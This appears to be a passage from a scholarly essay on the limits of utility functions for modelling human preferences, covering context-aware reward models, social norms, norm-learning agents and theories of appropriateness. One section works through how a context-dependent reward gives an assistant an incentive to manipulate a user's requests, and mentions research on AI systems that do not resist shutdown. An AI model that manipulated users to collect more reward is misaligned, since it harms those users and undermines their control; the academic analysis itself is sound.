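Suppose handing over £20 raises utility by 3 if it repays a loan and lowers utility by 1 otherwise. A utility function can then account for promises by including the whole past as context, which is Russell's answer in mathematical form. But computing the reward, or change in utility, may require a complete memory of everything that has happened.

Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step (a Markov reward). Under this axiom, adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which can shrink or eliminate the difference but can't reverse it. Someone who keeps her word violates the axiom, because she would ordinarily rather keep £20 than hand it over, but would rather hand it over after borrowing £20. Bowling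 and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

The practical remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. The loan example needs only an entry for "owes £20", and the walker example needs only an entry for the first move. If the state recorded the full history instead, four possible moves would give over a million different ten-step walks. Abel and colleagues doubt for this reason that it is reasonable to learn rewards based on the full history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formalisms such as reward machines, which track a few stages ("owes money", "has repaid") and change the reward when the stage changes. Someone still has to choose the stages or find a way to learn them.

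### Reward models that read the context

Whether adding context works in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to score a chatbot's reply given both the prompt and a written context. They note that human annotators agree only about 65% of the time on which of two replies is better, and they attribute part of the disagreement to missing context. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it.

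They split the task into two steps, identifying the context and then judging the replies in that context, and show that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step. Suppose the user is a doctor, for whom reply A is better than reply B by 2. Given that context, the model estimates the difference as 1.5, an error of 0.5. If the model has to infer the context and wrongly infers that the user is a patient, its estimate falls to −1, which adds an error of 2.5. The total error is 3, which in this case equals the sum of the two errors.

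Pitis and colleagues also describe an extreme case that amounts to the triviality argument. If the context can be "The preferred response is A", judging the replies takes no effort, but identifying the context is as hard as writing the best reply. They conjecture that between this extreme and having no context, the error in judging replies trades off smoothly against the error in identifying the context.

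GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data used to train and test the model. Each prompt has two replies and two contexts, and each context favours a different reply. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A reply about vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza is better for a nutrition class, and one about sales is better for a business competition. The contexts come as short criteria or as longer scenarios. The training set has 10,167 such pairs and the test set has 1,000. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

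The table below shows how often each model agreed with the labels when it had the context. Without the context, every model scored between 50% and 52%, as it should have. In Multifaceted Bench, a dataset by other researchers, the context is a standing instruction to the chatbot.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
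| The same model after training on contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Multifaceted Bench is the fairest test of the trained model, because the examples for the other two columns came from the same source as the model's training data. The 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench suggests that the model learned something general about using context.

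Models also fail to apply contexts that should change their ratings. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give bad replies higher ratings, which should have lowered agreement with the original preferences to well below 50%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, agreement was 64.8% for the original Mistral model, 51.8% for the trained one and 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

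Adding context helped only slightly with people's actual preferences. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies, which raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the person had chosen before writing the context, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Much of that increase may come from contexts that reveal the answer, which is how U(a, c) = log p(a | c) achieves its perfect fit.

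A more encouraging experiment tested whether one context could cover many choices. GPT-4 Turbo played five users with different profiles and picked the replies each preferred in the test set. GPT-4, given another prompt, then inferred each profile from a small number of comparisons, and the trained reward model used the inferred profile to predict the remaining choices. Its average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two comparisons, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Thirty-two comparisons, far fewer than 46,080, were therefore enough to achieve most of the gain from knowing the true profile.

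But these users were simulated, and each user's preferences all came from a short written profile, so a short profile was bound to summarise them well. Real people's preferences may be harder to summarise, and the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tended to prefer answers written without facts about them. Pitis and colleagues themselves call for data from humans, with the contexts recorded.

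### Steering people into easier contexts

A context-dependent reward can create bad incentives even if it is right in every context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant with a reward R(s, c), where s is the state and c is the user's current request. For each request, the assistant does what the user wants. But if it plans ahead, it maximises the sum of its rewards over all requests, and it can increase that sum by changing what people ask for.

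Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 4 for each hour of helping with a tax return and 9 for each hour of writing poems. Its user wants five hours of each, which would give it a total of 5 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 65. If it instead spends the first hour talking her out of the tax return, for no reward, and then writes poems for nine hours, it gets 81. The assistant therefore has an incentive to manipulate her, even though the reward for each task is perfectly accurate.

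The comparison between 4 and 9 may be meaningless. If the assistant learned its rewards from people who compared tax answers only with other tax answers and poems only with other poems, the data don't determine how the two kinds of reward compare. Adding 10 to the reward for every hour of tax help would fit the same comparisons equally well, but the assistant would then talk her out of the poems.

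One remedy is to choose the levels so that no context yields more reward than another. This requires the designer to predict how much reward the assistant will get in each, and if tax returns turn out harder than she expected, the incentive comes back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that careful balancing might work, but they propose leaving some outcomes unranked instead. For any fixed schedule of contexts, such as five hours of tax returns followed by five of poems, the assistant ranks all the ways of carrying it out, so it still prefers a correct tax return to a sloppy one. But it doesn't rank anything it does on this schedule as better than, worse than or equal to anything it does on a schedule of ten hours of poems.

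The proposal extends Elliott Thornley's work on building AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Being switched off can be treated as a change to a context with no further reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale. An assistant of this kind would also have no reason to avoid changing the user's requests by accident. The proposal describes how a tool should behave, so it isn't a model of the user. People do rank contexts, for instance when they turn down a dinner invitation or change jobs.

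### Reason-based choice

Franz Dietrich and Christian List propose a middle position in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013) and *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016). Different properties of the options can motivate a person in different contexts. She compares the options by their motivating properties alone, using a ranking of sets of properties that stays the same across contexts.

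For the guest, two properties matter, being a piece of fruit and being the last one. She ranks

{fruit} above { } above {fruit, last},

where the empty set stands for taking nothing. This accounts for both of her choices and predicts what she will do with pears.

Context can change which properties an option has, as when someone eats one of two apples and the other becomes the last. It can also change which properties motivate the person. At work, a candidate's qualifications motivate a manager and kinship doesn't, but at a family dinner it may be the other way round. An unrestricted U(x, c) could record both kinds of change, but it wouldn't distinguish them. The distinction matters for learning preferences because someone who has merely stopped noticing a property may respond to a reminder.

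The theory makes testable predictions as long as the list of properties is limited. A person must be indifferent between two options with the same motivating properties, and must choose the same way whenever the sets of motivating properties are the same. If the list may include "is the alternative to Volkswagen", Herb's choices fit the theory again. Philip Pettit, who also held that people respond to the properties of outcomes, thought we can identify the right properties from our everyday understanding of other people. Mamou finds this unsupported, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a learner can hardly avoid some such assumption. A defender of utility functions can also point out that numbers can represent the ranking of property sets if it is complete and transitive, which makes reason-based choice a disciplined way of writing U(x, c).

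The choice of properties matters when the circumstances change. "Being the last one" and "being something that another guest would like" both explain why the guest left the apple, but they lead to different predictions at a table where nobody else eats apples. If she takes the last apple there, a description of her preferences has to mention what the other guests want.

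## Social norms and roles

A dinner guest may leave the last apple for any of four reasons. She may not be hungry, or she may like to see someone else enjoy it. People at such dinners may always leave the last piece and expect her to do the same. Or she may want the apple very much and expect no thanks for leaving it, but think that taking it would be wrong. Her choice is the same in all four cases, but the cases have different implications for the individual claim, which is that we can state a person's values without mentioning other people's attitudes, norms or shared activities.

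### Four reasons to leave an apple

If the guest isn't hungry, her preference is self-regarding and the individual claim holds.

If she cares about the other guests, economists would say she has a social preference, meaning that her utility function includes other people's payoffs as well as her own. One common version subtracts a penalty for each difference between her payoff and theirs. This function depends on other people's apples but not on their attitudes, so the individual claim still holds. The claim fails if she wants the others to get whatever they want.

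If she leaves the apple because others do so and expect it of her, her preference is conditional. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built her theory of social norms on such preferences. In *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) warn against confusing conditional preferences with social preferences. Someone with a social preference has a stable disposition, such as favouring equal shares, while someone with a conditional preference may share in one group and not in the next. We can't describe her preference for leaving the apple without saying what other people do and expect, so the individual claim fails.

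In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished commitment from self-interest and sympathy (Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. The claim that utility functions are individual is compatible with a commitment to stop torture, but not with a commitment to do whatever one's community expects.

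Sen also described two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. The second boy is making the same mistake as a learner that infers preferences directly from choices. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, which doesn't mean he is glad to have it.

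Defenders of utility functions can count commitments as preferences by defining a preference as whatever ranking a person acts on. A utility function can then record commitments, but satisfying a person's preferences may not make him better off. For example, a machine that learned from a boy who took the smaller apple out of politeness might keep giving him small apples, even though he would enjoy a large one more.

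### A utility function with a norm in it

Under Bicchieri's definition, a social norm exists for people who know that a rule applies to their situation and who prefer to follow it if they believe two things. One is that enough others will follow the rule (an empirical expectation). The other is that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). When these conditions hold, player i in a game has the utility

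Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ max max { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }.

Here s lists what every player does, and πᵢ(s) is i's material payoff. The norm Nⱼ takes what everyone except j does, s₋ⱼ, and gives what j ought to do, or nothing if the norm doesn't apply. The difference in braces is what player m loses because j broke the norm. The two maximums select the largest such loss to anyone but the norm-breaker, across the cases where the norm applies. The non-negative number kᵢ measures how much i cares about the norm.

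Two flatmates, Ann and Ben, can each clean the kitchen or not. If both clean, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so neither cleans, although both would be better off if both did. We now add the norm "clean if your flatmate does" and set Ann's k at 1.

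| Who cleans | Ann's payoff | Largest loss from a breach | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Only Ann | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When only Ben cleans, Ann has broken the norm. Ben gets 0 instead of 3, and his loss of 3 reduces Ann's payoff from 4 to 1. When neither cleans, nobody has broken the norm, because it requires cleaning only if the other person cleans. Ann now does best by doing what Ben does, provided her k is above 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the general result that a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each player wants to do what the other does.

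Ann's expectations therefore matter as much as her k. If she thinks Ben will clean with probability p, cleaning has an expected utility of 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, while not cleaning has a utility of 1 either way. She cleans if p is above 2/3. If she moves from a tidy flat to a messy one and stops cleaning, a learner that doesn't model her expectations will infer that she has stopped caring about clean kitchens, even though her utility function hasn't changed.

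So a utility function can include a norm. The scalar claim still holds, since Ann puts everything on one scale, but the individual claim doesn't, since that scale refers to a norm. The theorist also has to supply the norm from outside, because we can't work out from the payoffs or k that the flat has a rule about cleaning and none about cooking. Bicchieri makes a similar criticism of economists in *A taste for fairness*, a chapter on experimental games. She argues that anyone who says preferences depend on context needs a mapping from contexts to preferences to predict anything, and that nobody has provided one. Norms could supply part of that mapping, if we can find out what they are.

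Roles can enter a utility function in much the same way. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2010 model by Daniel Benjamin and co-authors, in which a person compromises between the action she privately prefers, x₀, and the one her social category prescribes, x_C. Her best choice is

x* = (1 − w)x₀ + w x_C,

where w grows with her attachment to the category. Suppose the manager hires his nephew after all. As an uncle he would like to pay him £40,000, while the firm's standards suggest £30,000. If w is 0.8, he pays £32,000. A learner that sees only the salary can't tell him from a manager who has no nephew and thinks £32,000 is right.

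### Keeping left in France

A learner might watch British drivers and find that 999 in every 1,000 keep left. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the best-fitting reward for keeping left is ln 999, or about 6.9, higher than for keeping right. This reward fits the British data very well, but a self-driving car that used it in France would drive into oncoming traffic.

A reward for driving on the same side as everyone else would have fitted the British data as well as a reward for driving on the left. More observations in Britain can't separate the two, because everyone else there always drives on the left. This is an identifiability problem like those in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but here other people's behaviour changed between the two environments.

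Defenders have a good answer in this case. Driving on the left is a convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes from a social norm because following a convention is in each person's own interest once others follow it. A learner that modelled oncoming cars and inferred that drivers dislike collisions would drive correctly in both countries without any concept of a norm.

Social norms are harder to learn this way, because people can often gain by breaking them without anything physical going wrong. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they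 carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An IRL system that was good at identifying which steps make an arrow fly might mistake the smoked feathers and spare arrows for wasted effort and drop them. It would then be breaking Awá rules, since the Awá associate bright feathers with the spirit world, and fire with masculinity and divinity.

### What separates a norm from a taste

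How people treat someone who behaves differently is one kind of evidence for a social rule. One Awá man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, when the usual maximum is 1.7, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as better evidence of a rule than the uselessness of the practice. The mockery isn't conclusive, because the man also doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so some of it may be about him and not his arrows. People also sometimes laugh at a harmless taste.

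When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, drivers changed sides overnight. They could hardly have done so if they had been following a personal taste for the left.

Experimenters can produce smaller changes by altering what people expect. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao with the dictator game, in which one person divides money between herself and a stranger. Some dictators learned whether most earlier players had been generous or selfish, others learned which of these most earlier players thought one should be, and some learned both. Each kind of information affected what the dictators expected and how much they gave. When the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference. The effect of learning about strangers' choices suggests that giving isn't purely a matter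 of taste.

People also evade norms. In another experiment, a proposer could offer to split $10 equally, offer to keep $8 of it, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers used the coin most often when the other player could see that they had used it. When the other player couldn't tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most often chose to keep $8, so many of them apparently cared more about looking fair than being fair.

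Evasion can hide a norm completely from a learner that only watches behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1972 study of starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik, who hunted alone so that nobody would be there to expect a share of the catch. An observer would have seen no sharing and might have concluded that the Ik had no such norm, even though the norm explains why they hunted alone.

None of these tests works every time. People often follow norms when nobody could catch them breaking one, so following a norm in private doesn't prove that someone has a taste for what it requires. It can also be unclear whether an act is a punishment. A man who refuses to lend his neighbour a ladder may be punishing him for an earlier offence, or he may be using the ladder himself.

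### Methods that learn norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that look for norms from the start. They extend a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several agents, by adding a set of possible norms. Each norm ν gives 1 if an agent's history h breaks it and 0 otherwise. An agent starts with a probability for each norm, updates it by watching others, and acts on the reward

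R′ = R − Σ P(ν | h) C(ν) ν(h),

where R is its ordinary reward, P(ν | h) is its current confidence that the norm holds, and C(ν) is how much it minds breaking it. (The experiments approximate this by having agents follow the norms they are confident of, or a random sample of likely ones.)

An agent can infer a norm from seeing others pass up something they want. Suppose an agent puts a 10% probability on a rule against picking apples on someone else's land. It sees another agent walk past such an apple, which would happen 95% of the time if the rule held and 20% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 35%, and after three such sightings it is 92%.

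The test environment had apple fields, a river that the agents had to keep clean for the apples to grow back, and separate territories. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as that cleaners must clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and chose from 68 candidate norms. It learned most of the five, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions of steps. It did badly on the rule that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples, and its average confidence in that rule ended at only 0.4. The farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay him and often failed, and the newcomer tended to infer that there was no such rule.

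By the end, the newcomer had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false norms were logically weaker or stronger versions of real ones. Others were rules that no agent had had a chance to break. For instance, the river never got very dirty, so the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when it is very dirty.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. A rule against eating too many apples survived with lifespans of only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even with lifespans of 600. Three learners that started with no norms still converged on some, many of which had no use.

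The experiments show that norms can be learned quickly under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the list of possible norms and designed the agents to want to comply, so there were no punishments. The newcomer also assumed that the others wanted apples. IRL infers preferences by assuming that no norms constrain people, whereas this method infers norms by assuming that it knows people's preferences. A learner that knows neither the norms nor the preferences faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because it cannot tell whether an agent that walks past an apple is respecting the owner or dislikes apples.

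Useless norms may be less of a defect than they appear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it has a direct material effect on someone else, and silly if it doesn't, though they stress that silly rules aren't silly to the people who live by them. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, with one as the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other as a bystander. The potential rule-breaker complies if the bystander is someone who punishes. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 when it is followed and loses 1 when it is broken, while a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they punish, and anyone can leave the group permanently. Ignoring that loss, staying is worthwhile if more than half the members punish.

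Group members don't know how many punishers there are, and silly rules give them more chances to find out. Suppose a member believes that 60% punish, as confidently as if she had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Seeing one more non-punisher lowers her estimate to 30/51, or 59%. If a crisis has shaken her confidence, so that her 60% estimate now has the weight of only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, one more non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may leave a group that was worth staying in. But if nine in ten interactions fall under silly rules, she can watch many bystanders before anything important is at stake.

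In simulations with 100 members per group, about 75% of groups with many silly rules survived a crisis of confidence for 250 time steps when signalling was only a small burden. Groups with few silly rules did worse. When the share of punishers had actually fallen, to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. In stable groups, where members had little left to learn, silly rules only added a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement.

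These results come from a simple model, so they are weak evidence about why the Awá smoke their feathers. They do suggest that a learner loses information when it summarises all rules in one reward function. In an emergency, a learner that weights rules by how strictly people enforce them may relax dress codes and speed limits equally, while the people it learned from would drop the dress code first.

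Language models have trouble even identifying what a group's rule is. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small language model into a group of models that discussed exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Otherwise they replied "No response." With only a record of the last ten discussions to help it, the newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a stronger model filled the role. It did much better with an added component that looked for a norm and edited its messages to fit, though success varied a lot with the rule and the model.

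In a further test, the other models also had habits that nobody enforced, such as adding the nonsense word "velmish". The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied, even when copying them carried a penalty. Paying attention to who got the silent treatment reduced this copying but didn't eliminate it. Children copy pointless actions too, but Wynn and colleagues note that children do this less when there is another explanation for the action. The rules in these tests were all about the form of a message, and a model might do better with norms that have a clear purpose.

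### Shared classifications and the body of law

In *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gillian Hadfield argues that alignment research started from the wrong model of society. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist who worked on both the Awá example and the hidden-rule experiment. In her view, every society has to get self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Societies do this by classifying actions as acceptable or unacceptable, through processes that range from gossip to courts, and people adjust their behaviour to the classification. This is different from giving everyone the same preferences or averaging the preferences people have. For example, two neighbours can disagree about whether loud music is pleasant and still both know that it has to stop at eleven.

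Hadfield and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had earlier compared reward functions to contracts. Employment contracts don't cover every situation and don't need to, because custom and law fill the gaps. A removal man whose contract mentions only boxes still walks around a vase that is in his way. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has nothing to fill the gaps in its reward function unless it can draw on the same norms and institutions. On this view, designers should spend less effort on completing the reward function and more on giving machines access to those norms and institutions. In her talk, Hadfield proposes building AI agents that can work out a community's norms, training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and having juries of ordinary people oversee what models do.

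A related objection is that no utility function can reproduce a body of law. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) reports this objection in a summary of work by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, who favoured learning values from behaviour over writing a utility function by hand. Arnold and colleagues argue that learning values doesn't solve the problem.

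Arnold and colleagues' first argument concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier, which raise the same difficulty as promises. They accept that adding the relevant part of the past to the state would remove the difficulty, but point out that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) provides no way to choose what to add. They prefer to write norms in a formal logic and have the machine maximise reward only among the actions that best comply with them.

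Their second argument is that people can set bad examples. Suppose a shopper wants a trinket that is worth $60 to her and costs $30. If a caught thief pays a penalty of $100, stealing is worth 60 − 100q dollars to her, where q is the chance of getting caught, and buying is worth $30. She steals whenever q is below 30%, and a learner that copies her values will steal too. The law against theft applies however many people break it, so no one can learn the law from shoppers' behaviour alone.

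How much this counts against utility functions depends on what "reproduce" means. If the state includes enough of the past, a utility function could assign −1 to every illegal act and 0 to every legal one, and so record every verdict the courts have reached. But a list of past verdicts doesn't decide new cases. Lawyers argue new cases in public, using statutes and precedents, and the losing side can appeal. Someone could add the result to the utility function afterwards, just as they could add the flatmates' norm once they knew it.

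### Aligning an AI system with its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this line of thought to AI. They propose that an AI system should meet the standards that go with its social role, rather than match the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. For a narrow system these are the criteria of its task, and for a general chatbot they are the standards of a good assistant. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards, which can differ from those of other systems.

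A client might ask a tax program to leave out some of her income. A program that aims to satisfy her preferences has a reason to comply, while one that aims to meet the standards of a good accountant will refuse and offer to look for deductions. A preference-based program could also refuse if it counted every other taxpayer's preferences, but it would then have to weigh her large gain against tiny losses to millions of people. A program that follows the accountant's standards doesn't need that calculation, because the profession and the law have already settled the question.

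The difficulty is that new roles lack settled standards. Accountants developed theirs over a long time, but there is no agreement yet on what a good general-purpose assistant should do when a lonely user wants to talk to it all night.

At present developers mostly answer such questions themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the constitutional approach, in which a developer writes a charter of principles and trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers against it. This lets outsiders read and dispute the standards. The constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 distinguishes clear rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", from judgement, which can adapt to new ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that judgement should in principle cope better when norms change. But judgement also depends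 more on what the model absorbed in training, which outsiders can't read. Under either approach, the company decides what the charter contains, rather than negotiating it with everyone affected.

### Bad norms

A machine that learned norms perfectly would also learn the bad ones. Bicchieri and Sontuoso mention Kenneth Arrow's 1972 models of job discrimination, in which employers could make money by hiring from a group that others discriminate against, but social norms stop them. In these models, acting on self-interest would do less harm than following the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites experiments in which punishment by peers kept an inefficient norm in place. A system that takes punishment as evidence of what people value would treat such a norm as especially important, and if it joined in the punishment, it would help sustain the norm.

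Asking people about their own attitudes can reveal that nobody supports an apparent norm. In a study from 1972, all the landlords interviewed said that they would rent a flat to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A model trained only on what landlords expect of each other would learn a norm against renting to unmarried couples. Data on each landlord's own attitude would show that these expectations were mistaken, and publishing the data might be enough to end the norm. Those who favour modelling norms therefore have reason to keep collecting data on individual attitudes.

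That won't help when most people sincerely support a harmful norm. One test is whether everyone the norm affects could agree to it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems treat rules as stored results of actual or hypothetical agreements, since working out an agreement each time would take too much effort. When a rule stops serving its purpose, the system should reconsider what those affected would agree to. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles serves no purpose once the emergency is over. Discriminatory norms fail the test if the people they exclude are counted among the parties, because those people wouldn't agree to them.

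This approach still relies on preferences, since people decide what to agree to partly by what they want. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* says that rules should change with the "interests and values of the stakeholders". But reaching agreement requires less information about preferences than summing utilities does. Suppose three patients must agree on how a hospital's booking system assigns appointments. Compared with having no system, one rule is worth 10, 10 and −5 to them, and a second rule is worth 3 to each. The first rule has the higher total, 15 against 9, but only the second is better than no system for everyone. Multiplying the third patient's numbers by 100 would give the first rule a large negative total, but the second would still be the only one that all three could accept. Agreement therefore doesn't require a common unit of utility. It also doesn't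 require anyone to rank whole lives or all possible outcomes, since each patient only has to compare a few rules for one system.

If several rules would each be better for everyone than having no rule, comparing each one with having no rule won't determine which to adopt. The outcome then depends on who is better able to hold out, or on a principle of fairness that the parties would also have to accept.

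The preferences people bring to the negotiation may come from the norms under discussion. A woman who grew up where only men speak at village meetings may sincerely prefer a rule that keeps it that way. Asking her in private, which worked with the landlords, would get the same answer as asking her in public.

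## Explaining behaviour by what is appropriate instead of by utility

The woman who prefers that only men speak at village meetings may have learned that preference from the norm itself. Leibo and colleagues think culture shapes people's preferences generally, so a model that begins with a utility function leaves out where the preferences came from. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest instead, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, that people act by completing patterns they have absorbed from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. They restated this proposal in March 2026.

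On this theory, a dinner guest who leaves the last apple need not weigh its taste against seeming rude. She acts as if she had asked, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" James March and Johan Olsen, who studied organisations, posed this question. Nobody has to ask it in words, since it only describes how a person puts information together before acting.

If the theory is right, all three claims about utility functions fail as explanations of behaviour. The guest would have no underlying scale of value and no fixed ranking of options, and what she wants would depend on her culture from the start. A utility function could still summarise her choices after she has made them.

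### Alice, the apple and the banana

The model treats a person called Alice as an actor playing the part of Alice. At each moment she receives a text observation, o. Her memory, M, stores earlier pieces of text, and her workspace holds whatever she is attending to now. A network, p, gives the probability of each possible continuation of a text. The network represents the common sense and customs that Alice shares with other adults in her culture.

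The workspace fills up one item at a time. Some items come from memory, where Alice retrieves whatever is most similar to the matter in hand. The network predicts others from what is already there:

zₖ ~ p(· | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)).

Here zₖ is the new item, and φₖ turns the workspace into a prompt, usually by adding a question. Alice produces the last item, her action, in the same way.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. She retrieves two memories, that she is hungry and that she likes to eat apples. The final question is what Alice does next, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. She eats it, and the episode goes into her memory, where it can affect later choices.

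She never compares the value of an apple with the value of a banana. We change her choice by changing the text. If she remembers that her friend Bob has just asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering a ban on eating apples would have a similar effect, but the ban would come to mind in many more situations. If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, she won't eat the plate, even though nothing in her memory is about plates, because the network already contains the knowledge that plates aren't food. She may also ask herself something else first, such as how long it is until her next meal, and if there is a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing.

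Leibo and colleagues see the memory that Alice likes apples as a conclusion she has drawn from her past behaviour and from the people around her, even though it looks like a preference. They cite a 1983 experiment in which people who had just described bad memories in vivid detail reported lower satisfaction with their lives as a whole. Those people seem to have worked out an answer from whatever was in mind, which fits Slovic's view that people construct many preferences when asked.

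### Conventions, sanctions and norms

Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. To test whether someone is sensitive to a convention, they imagine editing that person's memory. Suppose Alice remembers ten dinners at which a guest left the last apple. If we replace four of those memories with ones in which a guest took it, the weight of precedent for taking it is 0.4. Alice is sensitive to the convention if she becomes more likely to take the apple as that weight rises from 0 to 1.

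A sanction is something people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. Formally, it is information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. In reinforcement learning, a punishment is a number that an agent tries to avoid, whereas this theory treats a host's frown as text added to the memory of everyone who saw it. The frown can therefore change the behaviour of guests who did nothing wrong.

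The formal condition is too broad by itself. If Bob tells Alice that the apple is rotten, information from another person has reversed her choice, but Bob hasn't disapproved of anything. The definition therefore depends on the informal idea of approval, and Leibo and colleagues hold that what counts as approval is a matter of convention.

A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern must hold among strangers. Two flatmates' rule about cleaning the kitchen is therefore a convention but not a norm, although it would be a norm under Bicchieri's definition.

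Leibo and colleagues use these definitions to explain five regularities. What is appropriate depends on context, so loud speech is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema. Much of it is arbitrary, like shaking hands as a greeting. People mostly follow norms automatically, even when distracted. Norms can also change quickly. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and co-authors, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about a quarter of the group. Lastly, people maintain norms through sanctions, from frowns to imprisonment.

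Some of these explanations are stronger than others. The point about sanctions is true by definition. The theory easily accounts for context-dependence and arbitrariness, because any text can enter the prompt and people can copy any precedent. For the same reason, it would have fitted a society with the opposite norms just as well. In the theory, norms can change rapidly because everyone who switches sets a precedent for the next person, and game theorists have similar explanations.

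In this account, a new rule starts as an explicit memory, which a person has to recall. With enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the network and following it becomes automatic, taking one short completion. Deliberation is a longer chain of completions, which a second task can interrupt. Distraction should therefore disrupt rules that people have to recall more than rules they have absorbed. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments with this pattern, in which a distracting task interfered with unusual moral judgements that took some calculation, but not with intuitive ones.

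### Maximising as a learned procedure

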